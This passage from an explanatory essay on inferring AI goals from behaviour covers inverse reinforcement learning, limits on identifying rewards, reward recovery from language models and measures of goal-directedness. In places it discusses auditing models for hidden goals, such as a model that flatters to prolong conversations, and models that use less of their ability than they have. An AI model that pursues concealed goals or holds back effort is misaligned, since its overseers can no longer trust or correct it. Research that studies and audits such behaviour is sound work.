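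The model improves on optimality in one respect, because a reward of zero now implies a testable prediction. Every action then has the same *Q*\* and so the same probability, which makes a long run of moves toward the cheese evidence that the agent is not indifferent. This improvement depends on assuming that an agent with no preference chooses evenly. A related method, maximum entropy IRL, aims to reproduce the features of the observed behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) introduces it as a response to the fact that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour.

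### Ten trials with the three agents

Suppose an observer initially considers two hypotheses about each agent equally likely. "Wants cheese" predicts a move toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and "indifferent" predicts one with probability 0.5. There are ten trials, five with the cheese on each side.

The seeker goes toward the cheese in eight of its ten moves. The probability of its particular sequence of moves is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, if it wants cheese, and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, if it is indifferent. The ratio is 6.9 to 1, so the probability that it wants cheese rises from 0.5 to 0.87. But an indifferent agent would still go toward the cheese at least eight times in about one of every eighteen ten-move runs.

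In a log of movements, the disconnected agent stays still ten times. It would stay still whether or not it wanted cheese, so the probability that it wants cheese remains at 0.5. If the log instead records its commands, and eight of them point toward the cheese, the calculation is the same as for the seeker.

The fixed-habit agent goes left in four of the five trials with the cheese on the left and in four of the five with the cheese on the right, so it heads for the cheese in five of the ten trials. This result is 9.3 times as likely if the agent is indifferent to cheese as it is if the agent wants cheese, so the probability that it wants cheese falls to 0.10.

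| Agent | Log | Result of ten trials | "Wants cheese" against "indifferent" | Probability that it wants cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | Movements | 8 toward the cheese | 6.9 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Disconnected agent | Movements | No movement | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Disconnected agent | Commands | 8 toward the cheese | 6.9 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Fixed-habit agent | Movements | 5 toward the cheese | 1 to 9.3 | 0.10 |

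The last row can mislead. It assigns a probability of 0.90 to the agent being indifferent, the only hypothesis considered besides wanting cheese. But an agent that goes left eight times out of ten is unlikely to be choosing at random. The calculation only ranks the hypotheses the observer thought of, and here neither explains the behaviour well.

The observer could add two more hypotheses, "wants to be on the left" and "has a habit of going left", each of which predicts a move to the left with probability 0.8. If all four hypotheses start out equally likely, these two end up with probability 0.46 each, compared with 0.07 for "indifferent" and less than 0.01 for "wants cheese". More trials of the same kind would eliminate the other hypotheses and leave these two at one half each. They make identical predictions about every trial, although the agent has a goal only under the first. To tell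 them apart, the observer would have to change the setup, for example by swapping the effects of the two commands.

### Choosing the environment

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out how much an observer can gain by making such changes. A reward function is unidentifiable when several different ones fit all the evidence equally well. Amin and Singh first set aside the cases where this is harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second list is the first with 1 subtracted from each reward and the result divided by 3, so an observer doesn't need to tell them apart.

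The serious cases are those in which two reward functions differ substantively but lead to the same actions in the environment the observer has seen. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to a square *x*. It may want only *x*, or it may also want, though less, a square *y* that lies on some of the shortest paths, and pass through *y* whenever doing so doesn't lengthen its route. By moving the walls, the observer can discover that the agent also wants *y*, and that it will settle for *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most four. If the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent chooses *y* when *x* is seven steps farther away, then *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent, of what *x* is worth.

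If the observer can build any environment, a short series of experiments recovers the whole reward function. The observer first runs a knockout tournament to find the state the agent likes best. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or cross to the other state in the pair, which shows which of the two it prefers. The observer then pairs the preferred states in a new environment, and repeats this until one state is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state. The observer then places every other state on a scale from 0 to 1 by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, offering the agent gambles between the best and worst states, and can do this for all the states at once.

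The number of environments needed therefore grows slowly, in proportion to log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about twenty environments are enough.

Real observers have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. When this observer used only one maze, even the best of 1,300 combinations of maze and method misjudged some square by more than 5 on average. They propose choosing each new maze to maximise the number of remaining reward functions that the agent's response would rule out in the worst case. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible plan.

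No number of experiments can rule out a reward function that is zero everywhere, since an agent that cares about nothing may happen to act as if it cared about something. Amin and Singh therefore do not require their method to recognise such agents. This is reasonable after twenty environments, because an agent without preferences would be very unlikely to choose consistently across all of them.

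The assumption that the agent acts optimally is much harder to justify. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the result requires an agent that sees its whole situation, maximises its reward perfectly, and carries its skill over to every new environment without loss, as well as an observer who can freely design those environments. They think these conditions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. An agent that fails in an unfamiliar maze may still have the same goal but be less able to navigate there.

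### When the agent may be a bad planner

People also fail to get what they want, often in systematic ways that the noisy-choice model doesn't cover. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They define a planner as whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's competence, biases and errors. The observer has to infer the planner *p* and the reward function *R* together, and a pair counts as a possible explanation if *p* applied to *R* yields the observed policy.

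They assume that the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so watching the agent any longer would add nothing. Even so, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. For example, one could claim that Janet's only goal is to get rained on, and explain her dry afternoons with mangoes by saying that she is exceptionally bad at pursuing it.

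Most of these explanations seem absurd, and the natural response is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help, because three explanations that are just as absurd are also very simple:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the observed policy regardless of the reward.
- The reward is 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner is greedy, which means that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
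- The reward is −1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Suppose a woman who stutters has just made herself a cup of tea. The explanation with zero reward treats all her behaviour as a tic, so she wanted neither to stutter nor to have the tea. The greedy explanation treats every tic as a desire, so she wanted to stutter as much as she wanted to fill the kettle. Under the remaining explanation, she hated everything she did, and her planner always chose what she hated. All three predict her behaviour perfectly. The greedy explanation is also uncomfortably close to the simple version of the action-based theory, on which people want whatever they are disposed to do.

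In the argument about simplicity, the complexity of an explanation is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For any planner and reward that fit, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy with very little extra code, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. Each of the absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can get.

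A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captures human biases has to specify this effect and hundreds of others, and in each case draw a line between a bias and an unusual taste. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. They support it partly with evidence that people draw this line differently. In a 1984 study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

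One objection to the theorem is that the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one symbol long. A better objection is that the shortest description of a policy may already contain a goal. Nobody could write down a strong chess program's move for every position, but a page or two of code can describe how it searches and what counts as winning. The shortest program for the zero-reward explanation would then contain the real planner and the real reward, plus a line declaring the reward to be zero, and an observer who found it could read the goal from the code. Simplicity may therefore help more than the theorem suggests when a system has a simple goal and a fairly competent planner.

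Preferring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish a goal from its exact opposite. We can take any explanation, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back before planning. The new explanation fits the behaviour just as well and is about equally simple. It would say that a chess program wants to lose but plans as if it wanted to win.

The same problem affects the cheese calculation. "Wants cheese" predicted eight moves in ten toward the cheese only because it was paired with a planner that usually gets the agent what it wants. "Hates cheese", paired with a planner that usually takes the agent to what it hates, gives the same ratio of 6.9 to 1. To choose between them, the observer needs a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which no observation of the agent can supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and compare the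 need for it to Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply statements about what ought to be. People infer each other's goals every day and largely agree, so they must share such assumptions.

The belief-mediated version of the action-based theory rules out, by definition, a planner that reliably steers away from what the agent wants. This helps an auditor, but it only moves the difficulty to the agent's beliefs, which the auditor has to infer from the same log of behaviour. An agent with sufficiently strange beliefs will look just like one with a sufficiently bad planner.

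The assumption of rough competence has some independent support for AI systems. Training keeps policies that score well, so a system that wanted high scores and reliably avoided them would not have lasted. But this supports only the claim that the system is good at getting something, which may not be the score. A wrong guess about the reward can do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that if an observer assumes nothing about the planner and acts on a guess about the agent's reward, then whatever the observer does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

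### How wrong the assumption may be

Every practical method assumes some planner, and the assumption is nearly always wrong in its details. Skalse and Abate calculated how wrong it can be before the inference fails even with unlimited data. Their weaker standard of success requires the recovered reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. An auditor who wants to know which of two imperfect outcomes a system would prefer needs the stronger standard.

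The optimality model tolerates no error under either standard. The noisy-choice model meets the weaker standard for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often in every situation, whatever the exact probabilities are. Under the stronger standard, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value of β.

These results set a limit on how much a tic can mislead an observer who uses the noisy-choice model. If a man stutters on 20 per cent of the words that begin with a certain consonant, the observer will treat the stutter as an error and correctly infer that he would rather speak fluently. If he stutters on 60 per cent of them, the observer will infer that he values stuttering most whenever he comes to that consonant, even though his desires may be the same in both cases. The same applies to a language model's verbal habits, and the habits an auditor notices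 are likely to be the frequent ones.

Errors about the discount factor or the effects of actions are worse. None of the usual models is robust to either error, by either standard. In the maze example, the agent chose *y* over a more distant *x*. With a discount factor of 0.8, this choice implies that *y* is worth at least 21 per cent as much as *x*. If the factor is really 0.99, *y* is worth at least 93 per cent as much. Researchers often set the discount factor more or less arbitrarily, and Skalse and Abate were surprised at how much depends on it.

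An observer who is mistaken about the effects of an agent's actions can infer the opposite of its goal. Suppose someone has crossed the seeker's wires, so that the command "left" moves it right, and the seeker has learned to compensate. An observer who sees only the commands and doesn't know about the crossed wires will see it command a move away from the cheese eight times in ten. The observer needs to know what effects the agent expects, so a false belief the observer doesn't know about, like Janet's about the mangoes in the fridge, can be misleading in the same way.

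The standards are strict, since they require exactly the same best policies or exactly the same order. Skalse and Abate expect a slightly wrong discount factor to lead to only a slightly wrong reward, but leave the proof to later work. They also note that some of the negative results may disappear if the observer knows in advance that the reward has a simple form, such as being given for only one outcome.

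### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models, mostly by giving a model a goal and then trying to recover it. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) used two versions of Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both tiny by current standards. The researchers trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then treated the trained model as an expert whose reward they didn't know. The IRL method looked for a reward that scores the expert's non-toxic text above toxic text by a clear margin. This reward had to be a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses to represent a text.

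The recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model dropped to 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train fresh copies of the models. The smaller model's probability of toxic output was 12.4 per cent before this training, 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent.

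The method recovered the larger model's supposed goal more accurately than the smaller model's, even though training had barely changed how often the larger model produced toxic text. This is probably because the method learned from pairs that set toxic sentences against non-toxic ones. Those pairs already point to a reward that separates the two, so recovering it may not reveal much about what the trained model pursues. The experiment shows that a reward can be recovered when the observer already knows which contrast to look for, but an auditor who suspects an unknown goal doesn't have that knowledge.

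The method also produced a different reward function after each of its 60 rounds of training. Eight of these performed about equally well on the small model, although some heavily penalised toxic text and others gave large bonuses to harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because it offers a range of interpretations to choose from. Some of the differences probably don't affect choices. By Amin and Singh's argument, a reward of −10 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text leads to the same choices as 0 and 10. Any differences that would change the choices are a reason to distrust any single reward function.

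*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, therefore computes a probability distribution over reward functions. It divides the evidence into five rounds and starts each round from the result of the previous one. On Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the range of plausible rewards narrowed from round to round. The method recovered a reward for avoiding toxicity well, but did less well with helpfulness, which is harder to define. Model size made almost no difference to the recovered helpfulness reward, which picked the better of two answers 72.5 per cent of the time with a model of 1 billion parameters and 72.9 per cent with one of 8 billion.

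A model trained on the reward from the first round alone learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, wandering off topic and breaking off abruptly. That reward had fitted the evidence, but it favoured outputs that clearly did not fit the original goal. The rewards from later rounds did not have this effect. Training on an inferred reward is therefore a stricter test than prediction, because it shows what the reward favours in cases missing from the log.

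Bou and colleagues overstate their method when they present it as a way for regulators to verify what a model is really trying to achieve. The calculation assumes that the model makes noisy choices that favour higher reward. More evidence narrows the range of rewards under that assumption, but it doesn't test other ways the model might turn a reward into choices. The range can therefore narrow around the wrong reward.

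Borrowing a planner that psychologists have tested on people can make the assumption more credible. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech. In its scenarios, someone has baked a cake or written a poem. The speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, then chooses among eight remarks, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The planner is a noisy-choice model whose reward has three parts: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a certain balance between the two. The researchers inferred the weight of each part from the remarks chosen by models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

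Murthy and colleagues could also check the inference by giving the models a goal. When a prompt asked for informative feedback or for kindness, the inferred weights moved in the expected direction, and moved more than people's weights do under the same instruction. This is good evidence that the weights track something real. The fit is less impressive, with an average squared error of 0.03 on held-back choices, against 0.06 for weights picked at random. The method also allows for only three motives, so its result will always be some mixture of those three. If a model praised bad cakes because praise tends to prolong conversations, the result would probably look like kindness.

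The hardest test so far involves an agent that acts in steps. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square. They fitted a noisy-choice model to its 3,194 moves, judging each move by the value of the square it led to. On moves not used in the fitting, the inferred values predicted 29 per cent of the agent's choices before it had reasoned about the move and 45 per cent afterwards. A random guess among the four directions would be right 25 per cent of the time.

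These are poor scores for a simple environment in which the researchers had set the task. The method is not the only cause, because it did substantially better on moves by a program that always plays optimally. Okcu and colleagues examined three cases in which the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so under the noisy-choice model it counts as some evidence that the agent likes its present square. The correct report makes a false belief an unlikely explanation. The agent more plausibly wanted to reach the goal and its planner failed, but the moves alone fit a desire to stand still equally well.

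## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) returns a reward function for any system, including one that pursues nothing. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that sets a room to 20 degrees whatever happens. The thermostat's behaviour perfectly fits the description that it wants the room at 20 degrees. So it makes sense to ask whether any goal predicts a system's behaviour better than chance, and by how much, before asking which goal it has. Researchers call the degree to which a goal predicts a system's behaviour its goal-directedness.

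*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and turns this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is.

### From a candidate goal to a score

In the example, a mouse heads for a piece of cheese with probability 0.8, which makes it the same as the seeker. The observer first picks a candidate goal and writes it as a utility function, which here is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for reaching the empty place.

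The observer then works out how an agent with that goal would behave at each level of success. There are many ways to reach the cheese 80 per cent of the time. For example, an agent could always succeed when the cheese is on the right and succeed 60 per cent of the time when it is on the left. MacDermott and colleagues choose the most random policy with the given success rate, because any other policy would contain a pattern that the goal doesn't explain. Here, that policy heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. Doing the same for every achievable success rate gives a family of policies, from one that always reaches the cheese to one that always misses it. For a single choice like this one, these are the noisy-choice model's policies, one for each value of β, so the observer doesn't have to guess β.

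Next, the observer finds the policy in the family that best predicts what the agent does. The observer measures prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the agent's action. This average is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The best predictor of the seeker is the policy with probability 0.8, which gets 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two actions gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The seeker's score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. An agent that always reached the cheese would score 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

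In general, the score of a policy π for a utility function *U* is

max E[Σ (ln π′(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*n*))]

where π′ ranges over the family of policies for *U*, *n* is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over what happens when the agent follows π.

### What the scores mean

| Agent | Score for reaching the cheese | Score for being on the left |
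|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Seeker | 0.19 | 0 |
| Fixed-habit agent | 0 | 0.19 |
| Disconnected agent | 0 | 0 |
| Avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |

The score is the average amount of evidence per trial for the goal over random behaviour. Ten trials of the seeker provide 1.93 units of evidence. Since e^1.93 is 6.9, this matches the earlier calculation, in which eight moves in ten favoured "wants cheese" over "indifferent" by a factor of 6.9. Longer tasks and tasks with more options allow higher scores, so raw scores from different tasks are not comparable.

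The fixed-habit agent scores 0 for the cheese because it reaches the cheese half the time, as a random agent would. Its score would be 0.12 if the cheese were on the left in 90 per cent of trials, and 0.19 if the cheese were always on the left. The measure covers only the situations the agent meets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places.

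In the last row, an agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high for reaching it as the seeker does, because the family of policies includes those that do worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely it is that the agent's results are an accident. They also suggest a simple fix, making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than random. The avoider would then score −0.19 for reaching the cheese and 0.19 for missing it. This convention is sensible, but it assumes that agents tend to get what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no observation of an agent can establish that.

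### Why the disconnected agent scores zero

The disconnected agent cannot change its chance of reaching the cheese, so every policy has the same success rate. The most random policy with that rate is to issue commands at random, so the goal predicts the agent's commands no better than a random guess. The agent therefore scores 0, even though its commands point toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.3 that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

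The proposition gives the measure the same implication about paralysis that critics object to in the action-based theory. The measure is even stricter than the theory has to be, because a defender of the theory can say that the disconnected agent is still disposed to try for the cheese. The measure would therefore be faulty as a definition of wanting, but the limit is reasonable if it measures only evidence. MacDermott and colleagues present it this way when they warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't imply a lack of goal-directedness.

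If the commands themselves counted as outcomes, the disconnected agent would score 0.19 for matching its command to the cheese. But the fixed-habit agent would also score 0.19 for issuing "left", and any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way would get the maximum score for doing whatever it does. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model for goals about its own text would not be very informative.

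A better remedy is to score the commands as if the wires were intact. The disconnected agent then gets 0.19 for reaching the cheese, the same as the seeker, and the fixed-habit agent still gets 0. This is a numerical version of the reply that paralysis only masks a disposition. The observer has to justify the imagined wiring, for instance with evidence that the agent treats its commands as working. The remedy also can't be applied to Weather Watchers, because they issue no commands.

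### When the wrong goal scores higher

An auditor often has no candidate goal in mind. For that case, MacDermott and colleagues search a large class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. They tried this on a 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach the far corner while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blew it toward the edge.

When the reward covered one goal square, the best possible policy scored 37.8 for that reward. When it covered four, the best policy scored 18.9, because an easier goal can be reached in more ways, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The search found a utility function for which the same policy scored 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its route better than the actual reward did.

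The gap was larger for imperfect agents. An agent that acted at random one time in ten scored 2.4 for the environment's reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. This is likely because the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent was as likely to blunder beside the cliff as anywhere else. The cliff results illustrate a point made in *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how human override affects an AI system's incentives, that a high score shows that *some* goal fits the behaviour, not that the goal is the agent's own.

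To calculate the score, the observer must also be able to run different policies in the environment, so a log alone is not enough.

### Goals against mechanisms

A system that only follows habits or simple reflexes can also score better than a random guess, which is how the fixed-habit agent gets 0.19 for being on the left. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) therefore compares two hypotheses about a system. The "device" hypothesis describes it by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as turning whenever there is a wall ahead, and the "agent" hypothesis describes it by a goal that it pursues with occasional errors. The paper gives the two hypotheses even odds, then uses Bayes' rule to update on the system's moves.

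The test used a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. The agent hypothesis covered four goals, one for each balloon. The device hypothesis covered more than 100 trillion rules, each of which determined the next move from the previous move and whatever was directly ahead.

After the triangle had run in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds that it was an agent were over 900 to 1. It also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by following any simple rule.

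The result depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer includes. In one run, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then went to another. The agent hypothesis was far more probable than the device hypothesis if it allowed for changes of goal, but would have been far less probable if it hadn't. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the probability of the device hypothesis was 92 per cent, although neither hypothesis predicted the moves well.

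Orseau and colleagues' formulas score the device and goal descriptions equally for the fixed-habit agent. Suppose it goes left in eight trials out of ten. A device with an unknown tendency to go left would produce that sequence of moves with a probability of 1 in 495, and so would an agent that wants to be on the left and has an unknown error rate. For the seeker, the formulas slightly favour the goal. A device needs a separate tendency for each position of the cheese, which lowers the probability of the seeker's moves to 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 495 for an agent that wants cheese. The odds are 1.8 to 1 in favour of the goal, and rise only to about 5 to 1 after a hundred trials in the same proportions.

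*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains why small examples like these are inconclusive. Orseau and colleagues favour a goal when it gives a shorter description of the behaviour, but a choice between two actions already has a very short description. Similarly, a thermostat's rule, "heat the room when it is cold", is about as simple as its goal, "keep the room near the set temperature". By contrast, the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

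Kenton and colleagues also object that behaviour can serve a goal by accident, as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. In their example of an agent, a mouse usually goes right because the cheese is usually there. If someone moves most of the cheese to the left and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts to go left.

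This definition supports the test of swapping the effects of the fixed-habit agent's two commands. It also suggests testing the disconnected agent by reconnecting its wires the wrong way round and seeing whether it learns to reverse its commands. But Kenton and colleagues draw an odd conclusion from the definition, that a policy usually stops being an agent when training ends because it can no longer adapt, although the training process that produced it is an agent. Language models are less clear-cut, since a model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour when its prompt describes a change in its tools.

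### Unwilling or unable

None of these measures distinguishes an agent that isn't trying from one that isn't able. Arghal and colleagues make this point about behavioural tests in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

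Suppose separate tests show that the seeker can tell where the cheese is 90 per cent of the time and always gets where it means to go. It could then reach the cheese in 90 per cent of trials, but it does so in only 80 per cent, and a random agent would do so in 50 per cent. Its score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.75. If it could tell where the cheese was only 80 per cent of the time, it could do no better than it does, and it would score 1. MacDermott and colleagues' measure is 0.19 in both cases. For the disconnected agent, actual, random and best possible performance are all zero, so the score is 0/0, which is undefined. That seems better than concluding that the agent has no goal.

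Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The tasks used three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks, then used the errors from the separate test to simulate how well the model would build if it measured as carefully as it could.

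In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, one action in five went wrong at random and one status message in five contained an irrelevant Wikipedia passage.

Most models performed below their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

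Taking fewer measurements can be sensible, since an obviously short block doesn't need measuring twice. But most of the models also arranged the blocks worse than they could have. To test whether long conversations explained this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell far short of its estimated best.

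Calling the models "unwilling" may still overstate what the test found, because remembering to measure carefully while planning a tower is itself an ability, and tests of the task's separate parts don't measure it. Everitt and colleagues assume that models know how to combine the parts, and their logs mostly support this, although on three of the four tasks some models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers also left out runs in which a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which may have made the weaker models look better than they are.

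A model with strong goals of another kind could also score low. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short might skimp on measurements to be brief. The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so it can't detect goals the model already had.

In one of their additional tests, the researchers had planned to treat how many times a model measured a single block as a sign of persistence. But weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same command, much like a tic. The researchers reported medians to limit the effect of these runs, and acknowledged that the test doesn't separate habit from deliberate effort.

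### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections are variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every behaviour scores 0 for reaching it. Since 0 is also the highest score available, they say, every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed, whether the mouse is searching for cheese or wandering about.

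A score of 0 is the lowest possible and means only that there is no evidence either way. But this doesn't help the observer recognise that the mouse is searching. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, discusses a similar case from the philosopher Israel Scheffler, in which a cat crouches in front of an empty mousehole. Asking what the cat would do if a mouse appeared may not reveal its goal, because its owner might offer it salmon at that very moment, which would work like a fink. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it isn't crouching there for cream. Putting cheese in the grid therefore shows what the mouse is ready to pursue, which may differ from what it was doing before. An auditor usually cares more about what a system is ready to pursue.

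Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 on any set-up in which all of the mouse's options are equally good for reaching it, because the proof of Proposition 3.3 requires only that every policy does equally well. Rajcic and Søgaard think instead that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the observer sets up the model.

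Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is much stronger. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece, any piece, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. A mouse that presses a lever only because the lever releases food will therefore score at least as high for pressing the lever as for getting the food. The best reply is to separate the candidate goals by experiment, for instance by disconnecting the lever from the food and seeing whether the mouse still presses it after it has had time to notice. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but many of them don't affect what an auditor needs to predict.

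The measure also assumes a single agent. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice who move at the same time and respond to each other's choices, so that each choice causes the other and the calculation fails. If each mouse instead responds to the other's *previous* move, the causation is no longer circular, and the observer can treat one mouse as part of the other's surroundings. This works well when an auditor tests a system against a scripted partner, but badly when both sides are bluffing and adapting. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the computation needed to calculate every strategy then grows exponentially.

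Their general conclusion is that a score describes how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system alone. Abel and colleagues largely agree, arguing that any measurement of agency depends on a frame, which includes where the observer draws the system's boundary and what the observer counts as meaningful pursuit of a goal. But a car's speed also depends on what one measures it against, and people measure speed without difficulty. *The Veto Variable* gives a similar reply, that the measure is explicitly relative to a set of candidate goals. Two observers who choose the same variables and candidate goals will calculate the same score.

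A simple rule converts a speed relative to the road into a speed relative to a train, but no such rule exists for goals, and Abel and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose a frame. The choice matters because an observer who leaves out the variable that a system is single-mindedly pursuing can get a low score for that system.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to run systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without first specifying a goal. That would avoid some of the mathematics, but researchers who see a system persist still have to decide what it is persisting in, which means choosing between candidate goals.

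## Testing language-model agents by experiment

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence with a task in which a tower of blocks collapsed once it reached a certain height, and the model could give up or start again. A model that rebuilds may want a tall tower, may want to do whatever the prompt says, or may just be repeating its last few commands. All three explanations predict more rebuilding, so repeating the task won't distinguish them. The experimenter has to change the situation so that their predictions differ.

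Finding an experimental change that distinguishes two explanations of the same behaviour can take a long time. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a case from animal research. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. Psychologists first thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. But passivity might also be an animal's default response to prolonged shock, which it suppresses only if it learns that it has some control. For decades, both explanations predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Researchers then distinguished them by silencing part of the brain in rats that were ending their own shocks. Only the default-response explanation predicted that these rats would be passive the next day, and they were.

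### Making the outcome worthless

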